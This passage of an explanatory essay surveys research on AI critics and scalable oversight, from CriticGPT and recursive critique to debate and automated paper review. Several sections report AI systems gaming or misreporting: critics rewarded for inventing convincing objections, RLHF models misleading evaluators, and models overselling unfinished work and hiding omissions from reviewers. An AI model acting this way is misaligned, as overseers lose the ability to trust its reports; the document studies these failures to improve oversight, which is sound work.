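The researchers controlled the trade-off with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on a reward model, which learned from contractors' ratings to predict how highly they would rate a critique. The search first makes CriticGPT quote part of the answer, so that it has to comment on something. It samples four versions, keeps the two with the highest predicted ratings, and makes CriticGPT add another quotation and comment to each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

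$$r+\lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the predicted rating, $h$ is the number of quoted sections and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each section. Suppose a critique with two sections has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five sections has a rating of 0.4. The longer critique wins if $\lambda$ is above 0.2.

Changing the bonus therefore makes critiques longer or shorter without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged between two and five quoted sections per critique. Larger bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but also produced more nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for people rating answers, because finding out would require collecting separate training data with each one, which they considered too expensive.

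The predicted rating can reduce invented flaws only to the extent that contractors recognised them as invented. For strategic advice, contractors' ratings might mostly reflect how plausible an objection sounds. Picking the critique with the highest predicted rating out of 28 could then select the most convincing one rather than the most accurate.

### Can people filter out the false objections?

Contractors teamed with CriticGPT started with its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and probably raised fewer spurious objections because the contractors filtered some out.

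This filtering depends on being able to tell real objections from invented ones. Suppose a critic raises six real objections and four invented ones. A contractor who can test them might delete three invented ones and mistakenly delete one real one, leaving five real objections and one invented one. A contractor who can't tell them apart might delete half of each kind, leaving three real objections and two invented ones, so 40% of the list is still invented.

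A knowledgeable person will probably do better than that, for example by noticing that two objections contradict each other. But people can do worse if they delete whatever surprises them. McAleese and colleagues did not test how well contractors could filter critiques without running the code. Their experiment on choosing between two programs doesn't show this either, because the critics had failed to spot the bugs, so there may have been few real objections to keep.

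### Over-reliance on AI fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how the form of AI assistance affects people's judgment. In its experiments at Google DeepMind, raters decided whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid runs agreed.

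Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on those 280 sentences, or how it compared with no assistance.

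| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant difference |
| Verdict only | Significantly better | No significant difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
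| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| One argument for each verdict | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right but relied on it too much when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, because they helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing raters an argument for each verdict also avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help them. Raters had about twice as much to read as with any other form of assistance and may have ignored the arguments.

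Jain and colleagues therefore suggest showing people the evidence the AI found but hiding its conclusions. They used the AI's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later experiment with more experienced raters, the evidence alone made no significant difference to accuracy, but the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made the raters less accurate.

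The fact-checker could approve a sentence as well as object to it, so this was not a test of critics. Raters could also look for evidence themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat an objection that nobody can check. They might rely on the AI more because they have little other evidence, or they might become suspicious. The remedy works less well when the evidence doesn't exist yet, as with the water-filter company's distributor.

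### More accurate overall, but worse at catching AI errors

Later experiments found similar problems with other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% overall. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI was right, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

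In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to make people defer less to AI. They showed raters three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale, and hid the model's confidence. This hardly changed the overall accuracy of three-person committees (62.5% to 61.7%), but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet got about 35 in every 100 questions wrong, so committees corrected about seven of those errors, down from about 13.

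In another method, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and usually suggested answers to them. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but committees became worse at correcting Gemini's mistakes. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think this method had improved oversight.

Some of the questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Without assistance, committees judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. This fell to 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. People with AI assistance approved more unsafe plans, the second of the two errors. However, the assistants proposed answers rather than objections, and Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole drop. On average, the rules they tested for choosing between the human and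 AI answers did no better than using whichever source was more accurate.

### Rewarding critics for being convincing

Training can make critics more misleading. Suppose developers reward a critic whenever a judge accepts its objection. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest search finds a real flaw, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts a real objection, and $b$ the chance that the judge accepts an invented one. If staying silent earns nothing, inventing an objection pays better than searching honestly when

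$$b>sa.$$

Suppose a critic gets a reward of 1 for each objection the judge accepts, and an honest search finds a real flaw 30% of the time. If the judge accepts 95% of real objections and 5% of invented ones, the average reward is 0.285 for searching honestly and 0.05 for inventing objections. If the judge accepts 60% of real objections and 40% of invented ones, the averages are 0.18 and 0.4. Training reinforces whatever gets more reward, so the critic can learn to invent objections without intending to deceive anyone.

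CriticGPT's training carried some risk of rewarding misleading critiques, since its rewards came from predictions of contractors' ratings. Planting bugs in the code reduced this risk, because contractors could tell which critiques had found them. It helped less with CriticGPT's other objections, which contractors still had to assess for themselves.

Older evidence suggests that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks before and after such training. It reports that the trained models became better at persuading evaluators that wrong answers were right. For a fair comparison, the study took questions that both versions of a model got wrong and measured how often people approved the answers.

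The experiment tested answers, but critics trained on people's approval have a similar incentive. Developers could use the same method to test whether people accept more of a critic's false objections after training. They would need to know which objections were false, so they couldn't run this test directly on the ones that worry us most.

### Persuading people with more claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and researched them in advance, but in text conversations the AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers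 at raising money for charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from the amount of information it provided. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made it write at about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received additional coaching.

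People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The effects on opinion mostly faded over 5 to 10 months, but that would be too late for a judge who had already given a verdict.

In these conversations, models were instructed to persuade people about politics and charity, so the results are only indirect evidence about critiques. A judge reading a one-round critique faces no rapid replies and may have time to think. Still, the results suggest that a long list of objections could be convincing because of its length, which is a reason to be careful with CriticGPT's length bonus. Limiting the number of objections might make a critique less overwhelming, but it could remove valid objections and wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Hackenburg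 and colleagues argue that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI.

### When AI reviewers believe bad work

AI critics can be misled too. Ryan Greenblatt describes this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In his experience, models often oversold their work, especially on large tasks that were hard to check. They skipped difficult parts, claimed to have finished, and left the omissions out of their reports or mentioned them only in passing.

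AI reviewers often believed these reports, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer despite achieving less. When a reviewer noticed missing work, the original model might excuse it as future work or a documented limitation, and reviewers often accepted the excuse. The original model can put the same excuses in its first answer even if it has no chance to reply. A judge who then sees only minor objections may trust the work more than before.

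Greenblatt got better reviews when he told the reviewer what kinds of cheating to look for and not to trust existing descriptions of the work. These reviews gave a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases. Asking the original model whether it had completed all the instructions also typically led it to report that it hadn't. But he warns against letting a model write the instructions for its own reviewer, because this sometimes led to much less critical reviews.

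His account does concern AI critics, but it draws mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks, and Anthropic has since released newer models. He gave a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking the work may not be much easier than doing it.

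## Can a second AI check the first one's critique?

Greenblatt got better AI reviews by changing the reviewer's instructions. A judge could also leave the first critique as it is and ask a second AI model to critique it, assessing whether each objection is real and whether it matters. If the first critic claims that no distributor will accept the water-filter company's terms, the second might point out that two distributors in the same country accepted similar terms last year.

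Checking a critique could be easier than criticising the plan from scratch, because the first critic has already picked out what to examine. If the second critique is still too hard to judge, a third model could check it, and so on.

### Recursive self-critiquing

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and whether each further level is easier still. They compare the idea to a company in which managers assess their subordinates' assessments instead of checking every detail.

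In their protocol, two people separately answer a multiple-choice question and write down their reasoning. Someone else reads both answers, compares them in writing and gives an answer of their own, which makes a first-level critique. At the second level, a person reads everything so far, including two first-level critiques, and answers again:

$$C^2(Q,R_1,R_2,C^1_1,C^1_2)\to(T^2,A^2).$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the original answers, $C^1_1$ and $C^1_2$ are the first-level critiques, $T^2$ is the written comparison and $A^2$ is the new answer. The third level adds two second-level critiques. Since every critique ends in a new answer, the experiments measure whether people get the question right, and only indirectly whether they can tell a real objection from an invented one.

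In the first experiment, 32 graduates worked on five sets of 64 exam questions, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level. Accuracy rose with each level, but so did the number of people who had worked on each question. Wen and colleagues therefore counted each answer or critique as one unit of effort, so a second-level critique took five units in total. They compared it with a majority vote of first-level critiques that took about the same total effort.

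| Questions | One answer | One critique | Vote of critiques with equal effort | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The second level beat the vote by at most four points, which is fewer than three questions out of 64. But people did add something of their own, since they scored 90.6% in mathematics, where taking the most common of the earlier answers would have scored 81.3%. The researchers tried a third level on two sets of questions, and accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, three to four points above the best vote with equal effort.

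The results were less consistent when people judged AI models. Wen and colleagues chose harder questions, on which two versions of Qwen2.5 did better than the participants. Qwen wrote the answers and every critique except the last, which a person wrote.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Person judging AI answers | Person judging AI critiques | Person judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
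| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People were usually more accurate than the AI output they were reading, by up to 8.6 points, which is encouraging because they would have done worse than the AI on their own. But reading critiques instead of answers helped in only three of the four cases, and going one level further lowered accuracy in three of the four. The differences are small and irregular, so the experiment supports a single check on a critique better than a long chain of checks.

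When models did every step, they gained little from judging their own answers and critiques. On hard competition mathematics questions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 31.7% with a single answer and 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the three levels. It gave the right answer about 56% of the time when one of the two answers it read was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. A second-level critic reading two wrong critiques did hardly better, at 1.6%. A critique of a critique is most valuable in this situation, where all the earlier attempts are wrong. These are small models from 2024, so newer ones may be better at rejecting both inputs.

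### Training a critic with a second critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a critique of a critique to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs, and first trained a verifier to grade them. The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a score $s'$ of 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already given each proof a score $s$, and the verifier earned

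$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems, so a verifier that correctly scored a bad proof 0 could earn the full reward while describing a flaw that didn't exist.

To fix this, mathematicians also rated the verifier's lists, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. It assesses whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

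$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with an invented flaw now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The average rating of the verifier's lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ones, so part of the increase could come from the verifier learning to write lists whose mistakes the meta-verifier misses.

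Shao and colleagues later used the two checks together to label new proofs. The verifier wrote several analyses of each proof, and the researchers ran meta-verification repeatedly, taking a majority vote on whether the reported problems were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported problem held up, it got a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

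The finished model, using a great deal of computation, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. They show that the whole system works, but not how much meta-verification contributed.

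Critiques of proofs are easier to check than most because an objection usually claims that a particular step doesn't follow, and the evidence is in the proof or in known theorems. One fatal gap is enough to reject a proof, and mathematicians mostly agree on what a gap is, so their ratings are good data for training a meta-verifier. But if a critic objects that a paper's result comes from extra training data, an expert rating the objection might have to guess. A meta-verifier trained on such guesses would learn which objections sound plausible to experts. Showing where a fault is seems to help outside mathematics too. When *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applied meta-verification to images, marking the faulty region with a box worked better as a training signal than explaining the fault in words.

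Even for proofs, checking a critique is much harder without an answer key. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs that were difficult to judge, with experts' analyses of each. They used gpt-oss-120b to grade other models' critiques. When it could compare a critique with the expert's analysis, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. When it had to judge the proofs without that analysis, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones.

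Kong and colleagues also found that an AI can correctly reject a proof for the wrong reasons, which is the problem DeepSeek's second check was meant to solve. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but it gave reasons that matched the experts' for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

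### Does it help to use a different model?

A second model from another company might notice things the first one misses. Song tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Either a fresh session of Claude or a model from another developer then reviewed them.

A single review by GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Claude scored 28.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%, so switching to a different model doesn't necessarily improve the review.

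One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But on the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. The mixed pair may have done well mainly because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer than Claude.

Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their findings had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common and found about 96 between them. In fact, they had 35 in common and found 85 between them, and both missed the other 65. This doesn't prove that the two models had the same blind spots, because some errors may be hard for any reviewer to find.

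The other models also introduced new mistakes. For example, they sometimes claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because it wasn't in their training data. There is reason for some caution about the exact numbers, because the study is a single-author preprint, it used an automated program to match objections to errors, and its main comparison used Claude's best run.

Each of Song's reviewers read the work from scratch, and none assessed another's objections. The study therefore shows how much a second list of objections can add, but not whether a second model can remove false objections from the first.

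More rounds can make the list worse. In an earlier experiment that the October paper cites, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), Claude reviewed the same 30 pieces, asked questions about them, read the answers and reviewed them again. On average, a single review found 2.64 of the five planted errors and raised 5.23 false alarms. With the second round, these rose to 3.03 and 8.47. These figures show a small improvement in recall, although the October paper describes it as no improvement. Each new error found in the second round came with about nine new false alarms, but some of these may have been real flaws that nobody had planted.

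Song suggests that a reviewer starts to invent errors when it is asked for new ones after finding the easy ones. This is a reason for caution about asking for more criticism, but not about having a second model check existing objections, because that model doesn't have to find new errors and can delete objections. Long exchanges may cause other problems. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that most models got worse at finding defects over up to ten rounds of code review, and that they sometimes stopped mentioning unfixed defects.

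### Two critics with the same wrong belief

If two critics agree that an objection is real, the judge may feel much more confident. How much more confident the judge should be depends on whether the critics tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two critics assess 100 objections and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right about 64 objections, both be wrong about 4, and disagree about 32. When they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

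Now suppose both critics learned from the same trade magazines the false claim that distributors in a certain country never accept exclusive contracts. This belief makes them both wrong about the same 15 objections. Each is also wrong about five objections that the other gets right. Each critic is still right about 80 of the 100 objections. But they now agree on 90 and are right about only 75 of those, or 83%, so the second critic adds very little to the first one's 80%. They also agree more often than before, up from 68 objections, which could make them look more reliable.

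One way to measure this overlap is error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often that would happen if they were just as accurate but independent. In the example, $k$ is 0 for the independent critics and (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69 for the ones with the false belief.

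Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for whether models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it. They compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

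Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate. A second critic could favour the first critic's objections in the same way if the two make similar mistakes. Their mistakes may overlap less than those in the study, though, because written objections can go wrong in more ways than multiple-choice answers.

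Asking the same model again doesn't solve this. When Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations by one model instead of relying on one, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging reduces random variation, but all 16 evaluations can rely on the same false belief. Correcting that belief requires different evidence, such as a signed distributor contract.

### What could a reply from the author add?

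In debate, whoever produced the work can answer the critic, and may know things that no second critic could find in the document. For the hospital records system, the author might explain that another department already keeps a permanent archive of family histories, and tell the judge where to find it.

An exchange can also force a vague critic to be specific. Suppose a critic calls the distributor's terms "unworkable". The company could ask what terms would work. If the critic names a commission of 30%, the company could point out that the plan offers 35%. A critic who writes a single list never has to answer such a question, so a model checking the list has to guess what the critic meant.

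*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people tried debating this way, dishonest debaters dodged questions, or made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the researchers proposed cross-examination, which for AI debaters means saving a copy of the model when it makes a claim and letting the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a dishonest debater has to either commit to all the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

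A reply also gives the author a chance to mislead the judge. Greenblatt saw AI reviewers accept poor excuses for missing work, and a human judge might do the same. A second critic has no work of its own to defend, but it has less information about the plan.

There is little evidence on whether it is better to show a reviewer the answers to its questions or only the questions. In Song's two-round experiment, adding the answers made no significant difference. But the "author" who answered was a new session of Claude that had seen only the work and the questions, so its answers contained nothing the reviewer couldn't have worked out. The reviewer also sometimes criticised the answers instead of the work.

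### Arguments with no findable flaw

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem that replies don't solve. In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step is at fault. The argument is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find the flaw.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller ones that nobody has found. A dishonest debater could choose a number $X$ and argue that RSA-2048 has no factors below $X$ and none above it, so it must be prime. An honest opponent can use a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But the opponent can't say which one without knowing more about the factors. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains a mistake somewhere.

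Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could probably see through this particular trick. They thought the problem was more serious in their debates about physics, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had studied. The dishonest debater picks claims that sound reasonable and would support the wrong answer if true, without knowing which of them are false. An honest argument can look similar, since it may also be long and depend on every step.

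Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A critic who knows from experience that the conclusion is wrong can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a critic could also say of a sound argument. A second critic can't confirm the objection, and if the judge's sample missed the mistake, a reply from the author adds nothing because all 20 steps are correct.

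The critique, too, can be an obfuscated argument. A long, detailed case against a sound plan may contain one false step that neither the author nor a second critic can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a partial solution in theory. It proves that an honest debater can win by dividing an argument into solvable parts that together make the conclusion likely, even if the other side is unsure about each part. For example, a large set of tests can show that a program probably works even if no single test is convincing. But the honest debater has to find such a division, and there may not be one for an argument that fails if any step is wrong.

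### Does the chain end in a question a person can answer?

Every question in Wen and colleagues' experiments had a known answer, and people could usually get closer to it by reading more carefully. An objection to a piece of research may not raise a question like that.

One objection to the paper about honest language models is that extra training data explains the improvement. Suppose the old models had 100,000 training examples and the new ones had 150,000.

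At the second level, another model replies that the objection isn't serious. It cites a graph in the paper showing that honesty under the old method stopped improving after 60,000 examples. The judge can find the graph in a minute, and the original objection now seems weak.

At the third level, another model points out that the extra 50,000 examples were mostly about medicine, while the graph covers only examples about history. The judge can confirm this too. The medical examples might have helped even if more history examples would not have, so the original objection seems stronger again.

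The judge now has more relevant facts, and might have dismissed a correct objection if they had stopped at the second level. But they still have to decide whether medical examples would have made the old models more honest, which is about as hard as the original question. An expert could estimate this from similar studies, but a fourth critic could then dispute whether those studies are similar enough. The critiques of the climate plan lead to the same kind of regress.

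In other cases, the chain might lead to questions that people can answer individually, but there might be too many to answer them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even if an AI can check a short version of a computation, the version a person could check may be too long for the AI to write out.

The judge could settle the honesty dispute if one of the models found the right evidence, such as an appendix with results from training the old models on all 150,000 examples, which the judge could compare with the reported results. If nobody has done that training, a second or third critic can suggest it, but more criticism can't show how honest the resulting models would be.

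## Can an objection be turned into something a judge can check?

A judge can ask the critic for evidence along with its objection. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes language models better at arithmetic. Models trained with the old method score 70% on a test, and those trained with the new one score 76%. A critic objects that the gain comes from longer training. The judge can't tell whether this is true, but the critic can make it easier to check.

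### Quotations and sources

The easiest option is for the critic to quote the relevant passages. It could quote one sentence that gives 10,000 training steps for the old models and another that gives 15,000 for the new ones. The judge can find both in under a minute. This confirms that the training lengths differed, but not that the difference explains the gain.

Saunders and colleagues retrained their critic to support its critiques with quotations. When a labeler clicked on a critique, the program highlighted the quoted passages and showed buttons for jumping to them. This saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest run of words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time. Quotations might help more with a 200-page design, where finding the passages takes longer. The experiment did not count how many false objections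 labelers rejected.

Accurate quotations can still support a false objection. Both acid concentrations in o3's false alarm were in the paper, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture.

The critic can also cite evidence from outside the paper. For example, it might report that other researchers retested the claimed gains of ten earlier papers with equal training, and that six of the gains mostly disappeared. If the ten papers are typical, the judge could start from a 60% chance that the critic is right. But the judge has to confirm that the papers exist and resemble this one, which could take hours, and the critic may have left out papers whose gains held up.

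Software can do some of this work. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that flags references matching no real publication, checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them, and searches for related work the paper omits. On 300 papers, it caught 76.4% of the claims that annotators considered flawed or questionable. Turning off the literature checks lowered this by 14.6 points, more than turning off any other kind of check. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that automated novelty checks were often right without good reasons. They also missed older research that was scattered across many places or not covered by search indexes.

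### Assumptions and predictions

A critic can also name the assumption that a conclusion depends on and the result that would overturn it. The arithmetic paper's conclusion depends on the assumption that the old method would have gained little from another 5,000 steps. If the old method scores about 76% after 15,000 steps, the conclusion fails. Writing this down takes little effort, and the judge then knows what to look for. The paper may contain a graph showing that the old method's score was still rising when training stopped. If it doesn't, the judge knows which result would settle the question but doesn't have it.

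When the deciding result is years away, the critic can predict something that will happen sooner. Suppose the critic says that no distributor will accept the water-filter company's terms in year two, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance of that. The critic predicts that if the company asks five distributors for a non-binding letter of interest this month, at least four will refuse. The company thinks this is 90% likely if the critic is right about year two and 20% likely if the critic is wrong. If at least four refuse, the chance that the critic is right rises to 75%. Otherwise, it falls to 8%.

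A prediction can resolve quickly and still be useless. The critic might correctly predict that shipping prices will rise this month, but if a rise is equally likely whether or not distributors will accept the terms, the company learns nothing about its plan. Even a good early sign can mislead if the market changes before year two.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

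In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute used structured interviews with experts to generate questions of this kind. Eight superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, then estimated how much the answers would tell them about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the questions from the interviews that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This measures how much the forecasters expected to learn, not whether their forecasts would become more accurate, and a judge who has to decide this week can't wait until 2030 for the answers.

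### Running the missing experiment

For the arithmetic paper, the most direct check is to train models with the old method for 15,000 steps. The judge should decide beforehand what each result would mean. A score near 76% would show that longer training explains the gain, while a score near 70% would show that it doesn't. Scores might vary by about a percentage point between otherwise identical runs, so the judge asks an AI agent to do three runs.

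Suppose the old method scores 74.6%, 75.1% and 75.3%, an average of 75%. Longer training then accounts for about five of the six points, and the last point could be chance. The critic was right, and the paper's evidence no longer supports its claim, though the new method might still help on a larger model.

To test the objection that a control is missing, an agent has to change the experiment in one specific way. If it ran the released code unchanged, it would get about 70% and 76% again, which wouldn't test the objection, but it might still report that it had confirmed the result.

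FactReview mostly does the simpler job of checking whether a paper's code produces the reported results. An agent plans the experiments, and a person confirms the plan and its estimated cost. A result counts as evidence only if the run used the same data, measure and model as the claim. If the code crashes, the agent can fix things like file paths and software versions, but it can't change the experiment to bring the result closer to the reported one.

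FactReview's experiments produced valid evidence about a claim for only 8 of the 28 papers with code. At least one experiment finished for 14 of the papers, and missing data or other resources caused problems for 11. Without the experiments, the share of flawed or questionable claims that FactReview marked as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0% on these 28 papers.

In one simple, successful test, the agent checked a paper's claim that users could control the appearance of 3D city scenes with written instructions. It ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and found that the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene both times. A judge can understand this evidence without reading the code.

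Yue and colleagues report that the AI models cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and that the average total was $14.40 for papers with a completed experiment. These costs are low partly because each paper was limited to one hour and one graphics processor. Retraining a large language model would cost far more.

They also tested whether the reports helped people. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience found an average of 9.4 known issues per paper in 25 minutes with FactReview's report, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. With a report from Codex, a general coding agent, they found 7.1 in 34 minutes. Since so few papers had successful runs, most of this improvement probably came from the other checks. The list of known issues may also have favoured FactReview, because annotators started from claims that part of the system had extracted.

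Other systems do change the analysis. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. The system then identified choices the researchers had made, such as which patients to include, and reran the analyses with defensible alternatives. In 9.5% of the findings it had fully reproduced, it flagged a choice that might affect the conclusion. An expert still has to decide which choice was better. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a similar system in which no agent checks its own work.

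These systems can reuse existing data, whereas a critic who suspects that the registry recorded the wrong patients may need new data. An agent's concerns can also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them, but that does not mean two fifths were wrong.

An agent can find more flaws if it has a record of how the research was done. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested this with 50 claims from an AI agent's report on classifying stars, 25 of which had been altered to make the results look better. In identifying the altered claims, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 when it could search the full research record, but only 0.268 when it had just the report. In a small test with another paper, four people who could question an AI with access to the record found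 an average of 3.5 planted errors within an hour. Four others who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25.

In each of these errors, the report didn't match what the agent had done. The research record can show that a reported score is false, but if the authors correctly reported training for 10,000 and 15,000 steps, the record will only confirm those numbers.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences run such checks themselves. The conference's AI system would run a paper's experiments and compare the results with its claims before human reviewers decide whether to accept it. This would make it harder for authors to show reviewers only the runs that worked.

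### Scoring the work against a rubric

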